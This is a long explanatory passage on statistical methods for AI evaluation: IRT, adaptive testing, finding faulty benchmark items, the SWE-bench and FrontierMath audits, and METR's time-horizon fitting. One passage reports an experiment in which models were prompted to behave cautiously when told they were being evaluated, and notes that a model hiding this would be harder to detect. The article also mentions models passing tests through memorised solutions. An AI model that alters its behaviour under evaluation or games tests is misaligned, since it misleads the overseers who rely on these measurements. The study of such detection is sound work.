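Their own stability check supports the same conclusion. They divided the AI models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then measured how much of that discrimination the same items kept in the second half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28%, but they kept 68% when the model was fitted with priors that pulled extreme values back. On HarmBench, a similar benchmark, the priors raised the figure from 38% to 76%.

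Losses of this size could reverse the ranking in the four-item example, where Model B leads only if its one item has a discrimination above 1.5. If the true discrimination were 28% of an estimated 2, it would be about 0.6, and at 68% it would be about 1.4. Model A would lead in either case, provided that the other three items kept their discrimination. The highest estimates are partly due to chance in a particular sample, so the two-parameter model gives the most weight to the estimates most likely to be too high.

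### Shorter tests

IRT is useful in practice mainly because it can shorten a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three traits they found across the benchmarks (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm). On AI models held out from the fitting, these tests had 24%, 15% and 3% less error, respectively, than random sets of the same size.

Adaptive testing goes further by choosing different items for each model. The program starts with a provisional ability estimate, picks the most informative item at that level, runs it and updates the estimate before choosing the next. A strong model soon stops getting easy items. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1 to 3% of the cost of the full test.

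The advantage fades as the test gets longer. At 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. When the goal is to estimate the full pass rate, a large random sample already works well, so choosing items carefully adds less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test only reproduces the benchmark it came from, and that its items may not stay informative for future models.

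Adaptive testing could save a lot on an autonomy suite, because a single run of a long task is expensive. But an adaptive test can choose only from existing items, so it can't fix a saturated suite.

IRT can also flag some results that an evaluator shouldn't trust. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern of marks, even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, either throughout the test or only on certain items. A statistic for improbable patterns detected at least 80% of the selective cases in every variant, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It detected only 35% of the cases in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model resembles one that is naturally strict. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught most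 of those. The models were all prompted to behave this way, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be much harder to catch.

### Too few models, and too similar

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while an AI suite may have a few dozen models and thousands of items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined what this does to the estimates. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated marks under three common IRT models. Since they had generated the marks themselves, they could compare the estimates with the true values. They tried four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions:

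- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of plausible values instead of finding a single best one
- variational inference
- a neural network method

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size but give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. The abilities of AI models often aren't, because developers release models in families and generations that cluster at similar levels. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already given the failure of the normality assumption as a reason for developing a neural method, and Jiang and colleagues included a method of this type among their four.

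The simulations may even overstate how well IRT performs. They generated marks from the same type of formula that the methods then estimated, whereas real marks are also affected by faulty items, judges' mistakes and skills that a single ability doesn't capture.

These findings don't refute Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who used priors for this reason and had far more models than most evaluators. But 36 of their 192 models come from Alibaba, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Their random split also puts closely related models in both halves, which may make the discriminations look more stable than they would be for a new family of models.

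The problem is worse for suites that test dangerous capabilities. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data had 26 AI systems, which is very few for estimating a separate discrimination for each of 228 tasks. With so few systems, the Rasch model is probably the safer choice for ranking them, even though its central assumption is false. An evaluator who needs the discriminations should at least check whether the ranking changes when a family of systems is left out.

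### How a government evaluator uses IRT

The US government has used IRT to compare American and Chinese models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISI (2026) fitted a one-parameter IRT model, which it said it chose for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted the estimated abilities to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

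| Model | Estimated rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. IRT probably accounts for little of this disagreement, because the two used partly different benchmarks. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse than the leading American models on several tests that DeepSeek's report leaves out, some of which are not public. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance.

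CAISI used a one-parameter model, which does not estimate from the data how much each item should count. CAISI set the weights itself, giving equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. One of the mathematics benchmarks has 30 problems and another has 58, so each problem in the shorter one counts for almost twice as much. These weights are a judgement about what matters, but readers can see and question them more easily than discriminations estimated from 35 models, which might also be less stable.

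The single rating doesn't show how the gap between two models varies by subject. Under the one-parameter model, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 means that its odds of success are about 14 times as high on every task. If DeepSeek V4 passes a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should pass it 93% of the time. CAISI's results don't fit this well. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of cyber challenges and DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, but both scored 96% on one set of mathematics competition problems. A uniform gap could produce the mathematics result only if nearly every problem was either very easy for both models or too hard for both.

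The 32% is partly an IRT estimate. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the cyber challenges and used the fitted model to estimate its results on the rest. This is a legitimate use of IRT, and CAISI marks the figure with a note. But the prediction relies on the assumption that a single ability explains performance on everything from cyberattacks to mathematics, or at least that the cyber tasks fit the same pattern as the others.

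The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to another index on which the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant, whereas on CAISI's scale it is widening. The two indices use different benchmarks and different statistical methods, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the different trends.

In July 2026 CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds a separate fit for cyber tasks, which helps with the problem of relying on a single rating. GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on overall capability, but on cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. The overall rating alone would have slightly understated the model's cyber capability.

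The overall measure had also changed since May. The 15 benchmarks used in the July fit include older ones, which CAISI keeps so that it can place models from different periods on the same scale. The set has no benchmark for abstract reasoning, which was one of the five domains in May. A model that was unusually good or bad at abstract reasoning could therefore move in CAISI's ranking between the two reports without any change in its abilities.

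## Finding, repairing and removing faulty test items

Pass rates and item response theory both assume the marks are correct, even when a wrong answer key or a faulty test produced them. Reading every item by hand is slow in a suite of thousands, so evaluators can use the pattern of passes and failures to choose which to read first.

### How response patterns expose a faulty item

Stronger models should pass a sound item more often than weaker ones. Suppose five models pass 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 items in a suite, not counting the item being checked. The correlation between passing that item and the number of other items passed is 0.91 if only the three strongest models pass it, and −0.91 if only the two weakest do. In the second case, the answer key may well be wrong. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, as is a low discrimination.

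Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain why a negative correlation is suspicious. People who report only the share of items passed assume that this number contains everything the marks reveal about ability. That assumption implies the Rasch model, in which the chance of passing rises with ability on every item. For any two items *j* and *k*, with marks X and pass probabilities P, it follows that

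$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}(P_j(\theta), P_k(\theta)) \ge 0$$

across the tested models, because two quantities that both rise with θ can't be negatively related. A clearly negative value therefore means that an item is faulty or that the models differ in more than one ability.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. They collect the marks of many models on every item.
2. For each item, they compute its average correlation with all the others. They use the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each pass or failure as the visible result of an underlying continuous skill.
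3. They rank the items, starting with the lowest average.
4. Experts read the 50 most suspicious items and decide whether the wording is ambiguous, the key is wrong or the scoring program has misjudged the answers.

One flagged item came from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. It was a request, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", and models were supposed to avoid the stereotype. Some models didn't know that "bird" can mean a woman, so they wrote about actual birds and scored higher than models that understood the request.

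The method can also flag good items if a suite measures two abilities that are negatively correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' abilities on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests correlated at about −0.7 with their ability on a third, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. If an evaluator pooled all three into one suite, the method would flag many good items.

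A single correlation can miss an item on which models improve up to a point and then get worse. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for this with a four-parameter model:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, for instance by guessing. The ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it, which should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit two curves to each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, and the item goes to reviewers.

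### How often the flagged items are really faulty

Truong and colleagues applied their method to nine benchmarks, on subjects including school mathematics, medicine, Thai exams and safety. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 84% of the 50 flagged items. This figure does not measure how many faults the method missed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier researchers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and no single statistic found them all. The method did lead the reviewer to 16 invalid questions that the earlier researchers had overlooked.

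Many of the faults were in the scoring, not the questions. In one GSM8K problem, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Evaluators can fix this kind of fault by rescoring the existing answers.

Land and Bikel used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, most of which ask a model to pick the best of several responses. GPT-5.4 compared other models' arguments for and against the labels of the 200 most suspicious items. Leaving aside items with no single best answer, it judged 95% of the labels to be wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but strong models may share mistakes, and GPT-5.4, as another strong model, would tend to agree with them. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when neither answer was clearly better.

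A much simpler rule, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, did nearly as well. Of the top 200 items, 91.5% had wrong labels. The number of models seems to matter more than the choice of statistic. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, but this fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten developers. Few test suites for dangerous capabilities have results from that many, so their makers will have to rely more on reading the items.

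Even with enough models, a flagged question may not be faulty, so it needs checking. Land and Bikel's method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose labels they had assumed to be correct. Weak models answered these six almost at random, while strong models converged on the same plausible wrong option. If the labels are correct, deleting such questions automatically would raise strong models' scores by excluding a mistake they share.

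Correcting faulty items can change rankings a lot. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. GSM8K was saturated, so the faulty questions largely determined the order of the strongest models. Faulty labels can also inflate a particular model's score. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to judge other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

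### Three audits by inspection

Three prominent audits in 2026 relied mainly on reading the items and the models' attempts.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a problem and writes a fix, which must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI made this suite in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping the ones without obvious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that accepted only one implementation or checked for features that the description left out. In one case, a solver would have had to guess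 the name of a function, `get_annotation`, that the tests imported.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of repairing it. Better tests would not have solved its other problem, which was that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*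 reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Epoch AI, a research institute, chose to repair its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. It was developed with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any new scores came out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, as of June 12, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

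| Suite | How the auditors chose items | Faulty items | What happened next | Old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks that o3 didn't reliably solve | at least 59.4% of the 138 | OpenAI stopped reporting it | OpenAI gave no corrected scores |
| SWE-bench Pro | an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks | about 30% of the 731 | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation | OpenAI gave no corrected scores |
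| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the benchmark, then human review | 42% of 350 | Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12 | Epoch recomputed a selection |

In Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, 19 of the original 50 problems were affected by errors. If each error caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a mathematician who solved all 50 problems would have scored only 62%. The old scores would then have greatly overstated how far AI was from solving the whole set.

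The aggregator backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* summarizes Epoch's account that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. On GSM8K, a much smaller share of faulty items had a large effect on one model's ranking because the leading models had such similar scores. The share of faulty items is therefore a poor guide to how much a ranking will change. For a danger threshold, though, a rise in every score may matter more than a change in ranking.

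Epoch published new scores only for certain notable models but kept the first version available. Readers can therefore compare the two versions for some models, which is impossible when an evaluator simply retires a suite.

### The bias from auditing failures

OpenAI's figure of 59.4% covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that auditors examined. They found faults in 82 of them, which is about 16% of all 500 tasks. The auditors had looked where faults were most likely and didn't examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those may have had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

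Auditing only the tasks a model failed can inflate its corrected score. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, but the tests rejected ten correct solutions and accepted seven incomplete ones. An evaluator who audits only the failures will correct the score to 80, when auditing every task would give 73.

Choosing which tasks to audit by one model's failures can also favour that model. If the tests wrongly reject model A on five tasks and model B on five different ones, an auditor who checks only A's failures will raise A's score by five points and leave B's unchanged. OpenAI used its own model to select tasks, so scores corrected using the audit might have favoured OpenAI. But OpenAI published no such scores, and faults in 82 tasks are a good reason to distrust a benchmark, regardless of who finds them.

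The SWE-bench Pro audit did better, because it also looked for tests that accept incomplete work. Engineers selected this problem most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI agents did so for 4.1%. Such tests may have raised the best models' scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions. The audit may still have missed many faulty tasks, because people reviewed only the flagged tasks, not the other 445.

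An easy remedy is to review a random sample of passed items as well as failed ones. If reviewers find no faults in 50 passed items, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all passed items are faulty. METR's check for cheating has the opposite bias to OpenAI's first audit, because METR's reviewers look at runs that passed, so their corrections can only lower a score. Evaluators need to review both passes and failures to get an unbiased correction.

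### Tasks that no model passes

Statistical methods have a more serious weakness when a suite is meant to warn of danger. If every model fails an item, its scores don't vary, so analysts can't measure its discrimination or its correlation with other scores. They usually drop such items, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, although the items could help show what the next model can do.

Suppose a cyber suite has ten tasks, and evaluators have run five models on it. The strongest, model E, passes tasks 1 to 7.

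| Tasks | Models that pass | Correlation with the rest | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | all five | undefined | drop |
| 3 to 7 | only the stronger ones | positive | keep |
| 8 | only the weakest | negative | review, then remove as faulty |
| 9 and 10 | none | undefined | drop |

Task 9 is impossible because its tests check for a file name that the instructions never give. Task 10, which asks the model to take over a simulated company network without help, is sound but very hard. The marks for the two tasks are identical, so no statistic computed from them can show which task is broken.

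After the standard treatment, five tasks remain and model E passes all of them, so the suite is saturated. Suppose a developer then builds model F, which, unlike model E, can take over the network. Model F also passes all five tasks, so the evaluators see no difference between the two. If they had read tasks 9 and 10 and removed only the broken one, along with task 8, model E would have passed 7 of 8 and model F all 8. The higher score would have warned them of the new capability, which was the purpose of the suite.

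Land and Bikel also dropped items on which all the models agreed, but they read the 27 that every generative model had failed. They judged that 22 had the wrong label and the other five had no single best answer, so none was simply too hard.

Those 27 items don't show that items nobody passes are usually broken, because most of them offered a choice between two answers. A model guessing at random would get such an item right half the time, so it is very unlikely that more than 100 models would all fail it because it was hard. An agent that has to take over a network can't succeed by picking one of two options, so we would expect every current model to fail that task if it were sound but too hard for them.

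Evaluators can separate broken tasks from hard ones by asking a skilled person to attempt each task with only the instructions the model gets. Checking that the official solution passes the tests isn't enough. In SWE-bench Verified, the official solutions passed, since the same programmers had often written the fix and the tests together, but other correct solutions failed. If a task takes an expert several days, a full attempt may be too expensive, and the next best option is to compare the instructions carefully with the tests.

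Expert ratings of difficulty would make the remaining tasks more useful. We can learn little about a model's limits from a failure on task 10 unless we know roughly how hard the task is, and we can't estimate that from the marks until some model passes. FrontierMath already sorts its problems into difficulty tiers, from undergraduate work to research mathematics. METR's human completion times serve the same purpose, and they allow a task to count in the time horizon even if every model fails it. Tasks that people find hard are not always hard for AI, so evaluators should replace these ratings with estimates from the marks once enough models have passed.

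Until then, the untouched tasks can form a reserve. Evaluators would leave them out of the fitted statistical model but run every new AI model on them and report the results separately. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark made entirely of such tasks, all unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI says that probably not all of them are solvable, gives no percentage scores, and retires a problem once someone solves it. A suite that tests for dangerous capabilities should instead keep a reserve task after a model first passes it, because evaluators will want to know whether other models can pass it too.

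When a model first passes a reserve task, evaluators also need to read the run carefully. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. This was one of the first signs that the training data for OpenAI's models included the benchmark. It may be worth keeping a few broken tasks too, without counting them in the score, because a model that passes one has probably seen the answer or found a way around the test.

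## Changing the statistical model: the METR time horizon

Even when the tasks are sound and marked correctly, evaluators have to choose an equation to turn the marks into a published figure. In a note of 20 March 2026, METR tried eleven other curves on its existing marks. Among the reasonable methods, the longest 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the shortest.

### From marks to hours

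METR's equation gives the chance that an AI model passes a task that takes a skilled person a time *t*:

$$P = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

The function σ is the one from item response theory. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at another success rate *p*, we set P equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

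$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the bracketed term is 1/4. A hypothetical model with *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Another with *h* = 9 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 2.25 hours, almost twice as long, although its 50% horizon is shorter.

| Task length | Success rate if h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | Success rate if h = 9 hours, β = 1 |
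|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 23% |

METR finds the *h* and β that make a model's marks most probable. It groups its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

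*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which it based on item response theory (IRT) with two changes. METR sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, instead of estimating difficulty from the scores as IRT ordinarily does. It also gives each AI model its own slope, whereas the two-parameter IRT model gives one to each item.

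These changes have advantages. The result is in hours instead of on an arbitrary scale. METR fits each model separately, so adding a stronger model can't lower an old model's figure, which can happen in ordinary IRT. METR also has far fewer numbers to estimate, because it has many more tasks than models.

The drawback is that the equation treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The equation can only describe this as a chance of roughly one half on every task. Unexpectedly easy and hard tasks also make the fitted curve shallower, so β partly measures how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

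Because each model has its own slope, curves can also cross, as the two in the table do at about 6 hours. In the usual IRT models, a more able AI model has a better chance of success on every item with positive discrimination. Under METR's equation, one AI model can have a longer time horizon than another at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%.

### The penalty that METR removed

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not look for the most probable values of *h* and β. It maximized

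$$C \cdot \log L - \beta^2$$

where log *L* is the weighted log-likelihood of the marks and *C* was 10. The second term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians often use penalties like this (the technique is called regularization) to stop a few odd results from producing extreme estimates. But this one pulled β towards zero, which would mean that a task's length has no effect on whether a model passes it. METR had no good reason to lean towards that assumption.

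The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which affected strong and weak models in opposite ways. Most tasks in the suite are short for a strong model, so the data mainly determine the part of its curve where it usually succeeds. If the data show a 75% success rate on one-hour tasks, a curve through that point with β = 1 reaches 50% at 3 hours, while a shallower curve with β = 0.8 reaches 50% at 3.9 hours.

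For a weak model, the data mainly determine the part of the curve where it usually fails. If it passes 25% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 20 minutes with β = 1 but only 15 minutes with β = 0.8. The lower β also reduces the 80% horizon for both models, from 45 to 42 minutes for the strong one and from 5 minutes to under 3 for the weak one. METR found the same pattern in its real results, where the penalty had raised strong models' 50% horizons, lowered weak models' 50% horizons and generally lowered the 80% horizons of both.

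Kwa and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in 2025 and reported that the trend was not sensitive to regularization. That may well have been true at the time, because their best model, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes and the suite had plenty of harder tasks for estimating the rest of its curve. By early 2026 the best model was near the end of the suite, where a small change in slope has a much larger effect on the estimated horizon. Evaluators therefore need to repeat such checks as models improve.

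### How a better record can shorten the horizon

In its March note, METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The two invented curves above are close to the fits before and after this change, so they can show what happened. The steep curve implies that the model fails a one-minute task about once in 540 attempts, and the shallow curve implies about once in 53. One failure on such a task therefore lowers the steep curve's log-likelihood by 6.3 and the shallow curve's by 4.0. A failure on a 12-hour task favours the steep curve, but only by about 0.13, so it takes about 17 of them to cancel out one failure on a one-minute task.

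A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make the whole curve shallower. Since the medium-length tasks hold the curve in place around 6 hours, a shallower curve reaches 50% later. When METR removed the failures, a steeper curve fitted better and the 50% point fell to 9 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so there was little data beyond the 50% point to constrain the curve. METR saw a substantial drop only for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

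The failures that matter are probably on tasks of roughly 1 to 15 minutes, not on the very shortest ones. When METR also dropped the suite of one-step tasks, nearly all of which take a person less than a minute, horizons changed by less than 10%. Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes would explain why failures on the 1-to-15-minute tasks matter. If a two-minute task is about as hard as a half-hour one, models will fail it more often than predicted by a curve that assumes difficulty rises steadily with task length.

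### Eleven other curves

METR's alternatives try to reduce the influence of these failures in different ways.

| What METR changed | Versions it tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The slope | one slope shared by all AI models | a few odd failures can't flatten a single model's curve |
| The shape of the curve | a 99.5% ceiling on success, with or without allowing for repeated attempts at a task to resemble each other; a Cauchy curve; a Weibull curve | most of these allow for occasional failures on easy tasks |
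| The measure of fit | least squares, with a logistic or a Cauchy curve | a surprising failure costs much less |
| The assumption of a fixed formula | local regression, a spline, a step-like decreasing fit, a rolling average | results on short tasks have little effect on the curve at long ones |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice of method changed the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, as we would expect if METR's curve is too shallow. METR spent little time on each method and warned that some might contain mistakes, so the extreme results are less reliable than the overall direction.

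METR used cross-validation to see which curves predict best. It removed one family of tasks from one model's results, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared the curve's predictions with the model's success on the missing family. It repeated this for every family and every model. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because similar tasks from the same family would have remained in the data.

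The shared slope did best on both of METR's error measures. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average instead of towards zero, and predictions kept improving as it pulled harder, until all the slopes were equal. Most of the other logistic fits, the Weibull curve and local regression performed about equally well.

This result favours something close to the Rasch model. If every AI model has the same slope, METR's equation is a Rasch model whose difficulties are known in advance, and a model's horizon depends only on its weighted number of passes. With separate slopes, the horizon also depends on how long the passed tasks were, but METR's test suggests that this extra information is mostly noise. A shared slope also removes the strange result above because, for a given slope, an extra pass can only lengthen a model's horizon.

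Switching to the shared slope would lower the headline figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 30%, from the published 12 hours to about 8.4, based on a calculation from METR's other results. However, the test measured average error over the whole suite, so it is weak evidence about which curve is best near the end of the suite and no evidence about tasks longer than 30 hours.

### Private tasks only

Some of METR's tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. About 15% of the suite has both instructions and solutions online. Leaving these tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

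The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. All five in the suite are public. Claude Opus 4.5 passed four of them at rates between 0% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed three of those four on every attempt and the other on 86% of attempts. Each of these tasks also appears to be the only one in its family, and if so, METR's weighting gives it full weight.

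Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The goal in the RE-Bench tasks is to produce code or models that perform as well as possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore thinks the results are probably genuine. If so, the private-only figure mostly shows that a handful of tasks can add almost five hours to a horizon, rather than correcting for cheating.

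### Errors in the human times

The equation treats each task's human time as exact. METR compared the times of people who had completed the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 4. Such estimates are probably most common among the longest tasks, which are the hardest to get people to finish.

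These errors don't simply cancel out. Some tasks have very long recorded times because the person who did them was unusually slow. If a task should take 5 hours but the only person who finished it needed 15, a model that passes gets credit for a 15-hour task. METR expects such errors to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models and to lower 80% horizons in general.

METR first tested this by treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which METR took as a sign that they were not caused by a few tasks whose lengths had been greatly overestimated. That is reassuring, but any horizon above 8 hours is then purely an extrapolation, because the altered suite has no tasks longer than 8 hours.

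The second test was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. We can't remove the errors from the human times, but we can add more and see what happens:

1. METR multiplies the recorded task lengths by random factors and refits the horizon. It does this 200 times for each amount of added noise, λ, where λ = 1 means as much noise again as the data already contain.
2. It fits the curve $H(\lambda) = H_{\text{obs}}\, e^{k\lambda}$ to the results, where $H_{\text{obs}}$ is the horizon from the original data.
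3. It sets λ to −1, which stands for data without noise, and gets a corrected horizon of $H_{\text{obs}}\, e^{-k}$.

The correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR then combined the correction with some of the other curves and with the private tasks. The values in the first column of the table are calculated from METR's percentage changes, except for the published figure.

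| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with a shared slope | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The curves agree much better after the correction. A likely reason is that errors in the human times make fitted slopes too shallow, which matters less if one slope has to fit every model. This agreement does not prove that the correction is right, because all four curves use the same noise estimate.

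METR put little weight on the exact numbers. When it added as much noise as the data already had, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. METR could not rule out a true correction anywhere from 0 to 60%. The figures for private tasks are also close to the lower end of METR's confidence interval, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. Several defensible choices that each lower the estimate can together reduce it to less than half the published horizon.

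Another error in the human times works in the opposite direction. METR counts only successful attempts, and people who finish a hard task tend to be the faster ones, so the recorded times may be too short. Kwa and colleagues noted that people failed more than half their attempts at many of the longer tasks. When the researchers fitted their curve to the human results, people had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. The researchers considered the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, partly because the payment scheme rewarded giving up early.

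Combining ErnestScribbler's 28 to 47% increase for failed human attempts with METR's 36% reduction would put Claude Opus 4.6 only 6 to 18% below its published time horizon. This calculation is crude because the two corrections overlap and ErnestScribbler's range is not specific to this model, but it suggests that applying either correction alone could make the estimate less accurate.

ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The intervals treat errors on different tasks as independent, so many of the errors average out, but an error that affects all tasks in the same way would not. If METR's testers were all slower or faster than the relevant professionals by as much as testers typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

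### Criticism from outside METR

Critics have complained that METR has too few tasks at the lengths that matter most. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where most leading models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because its failure on all six tasks between two and four hours pulled the fitted curve down.

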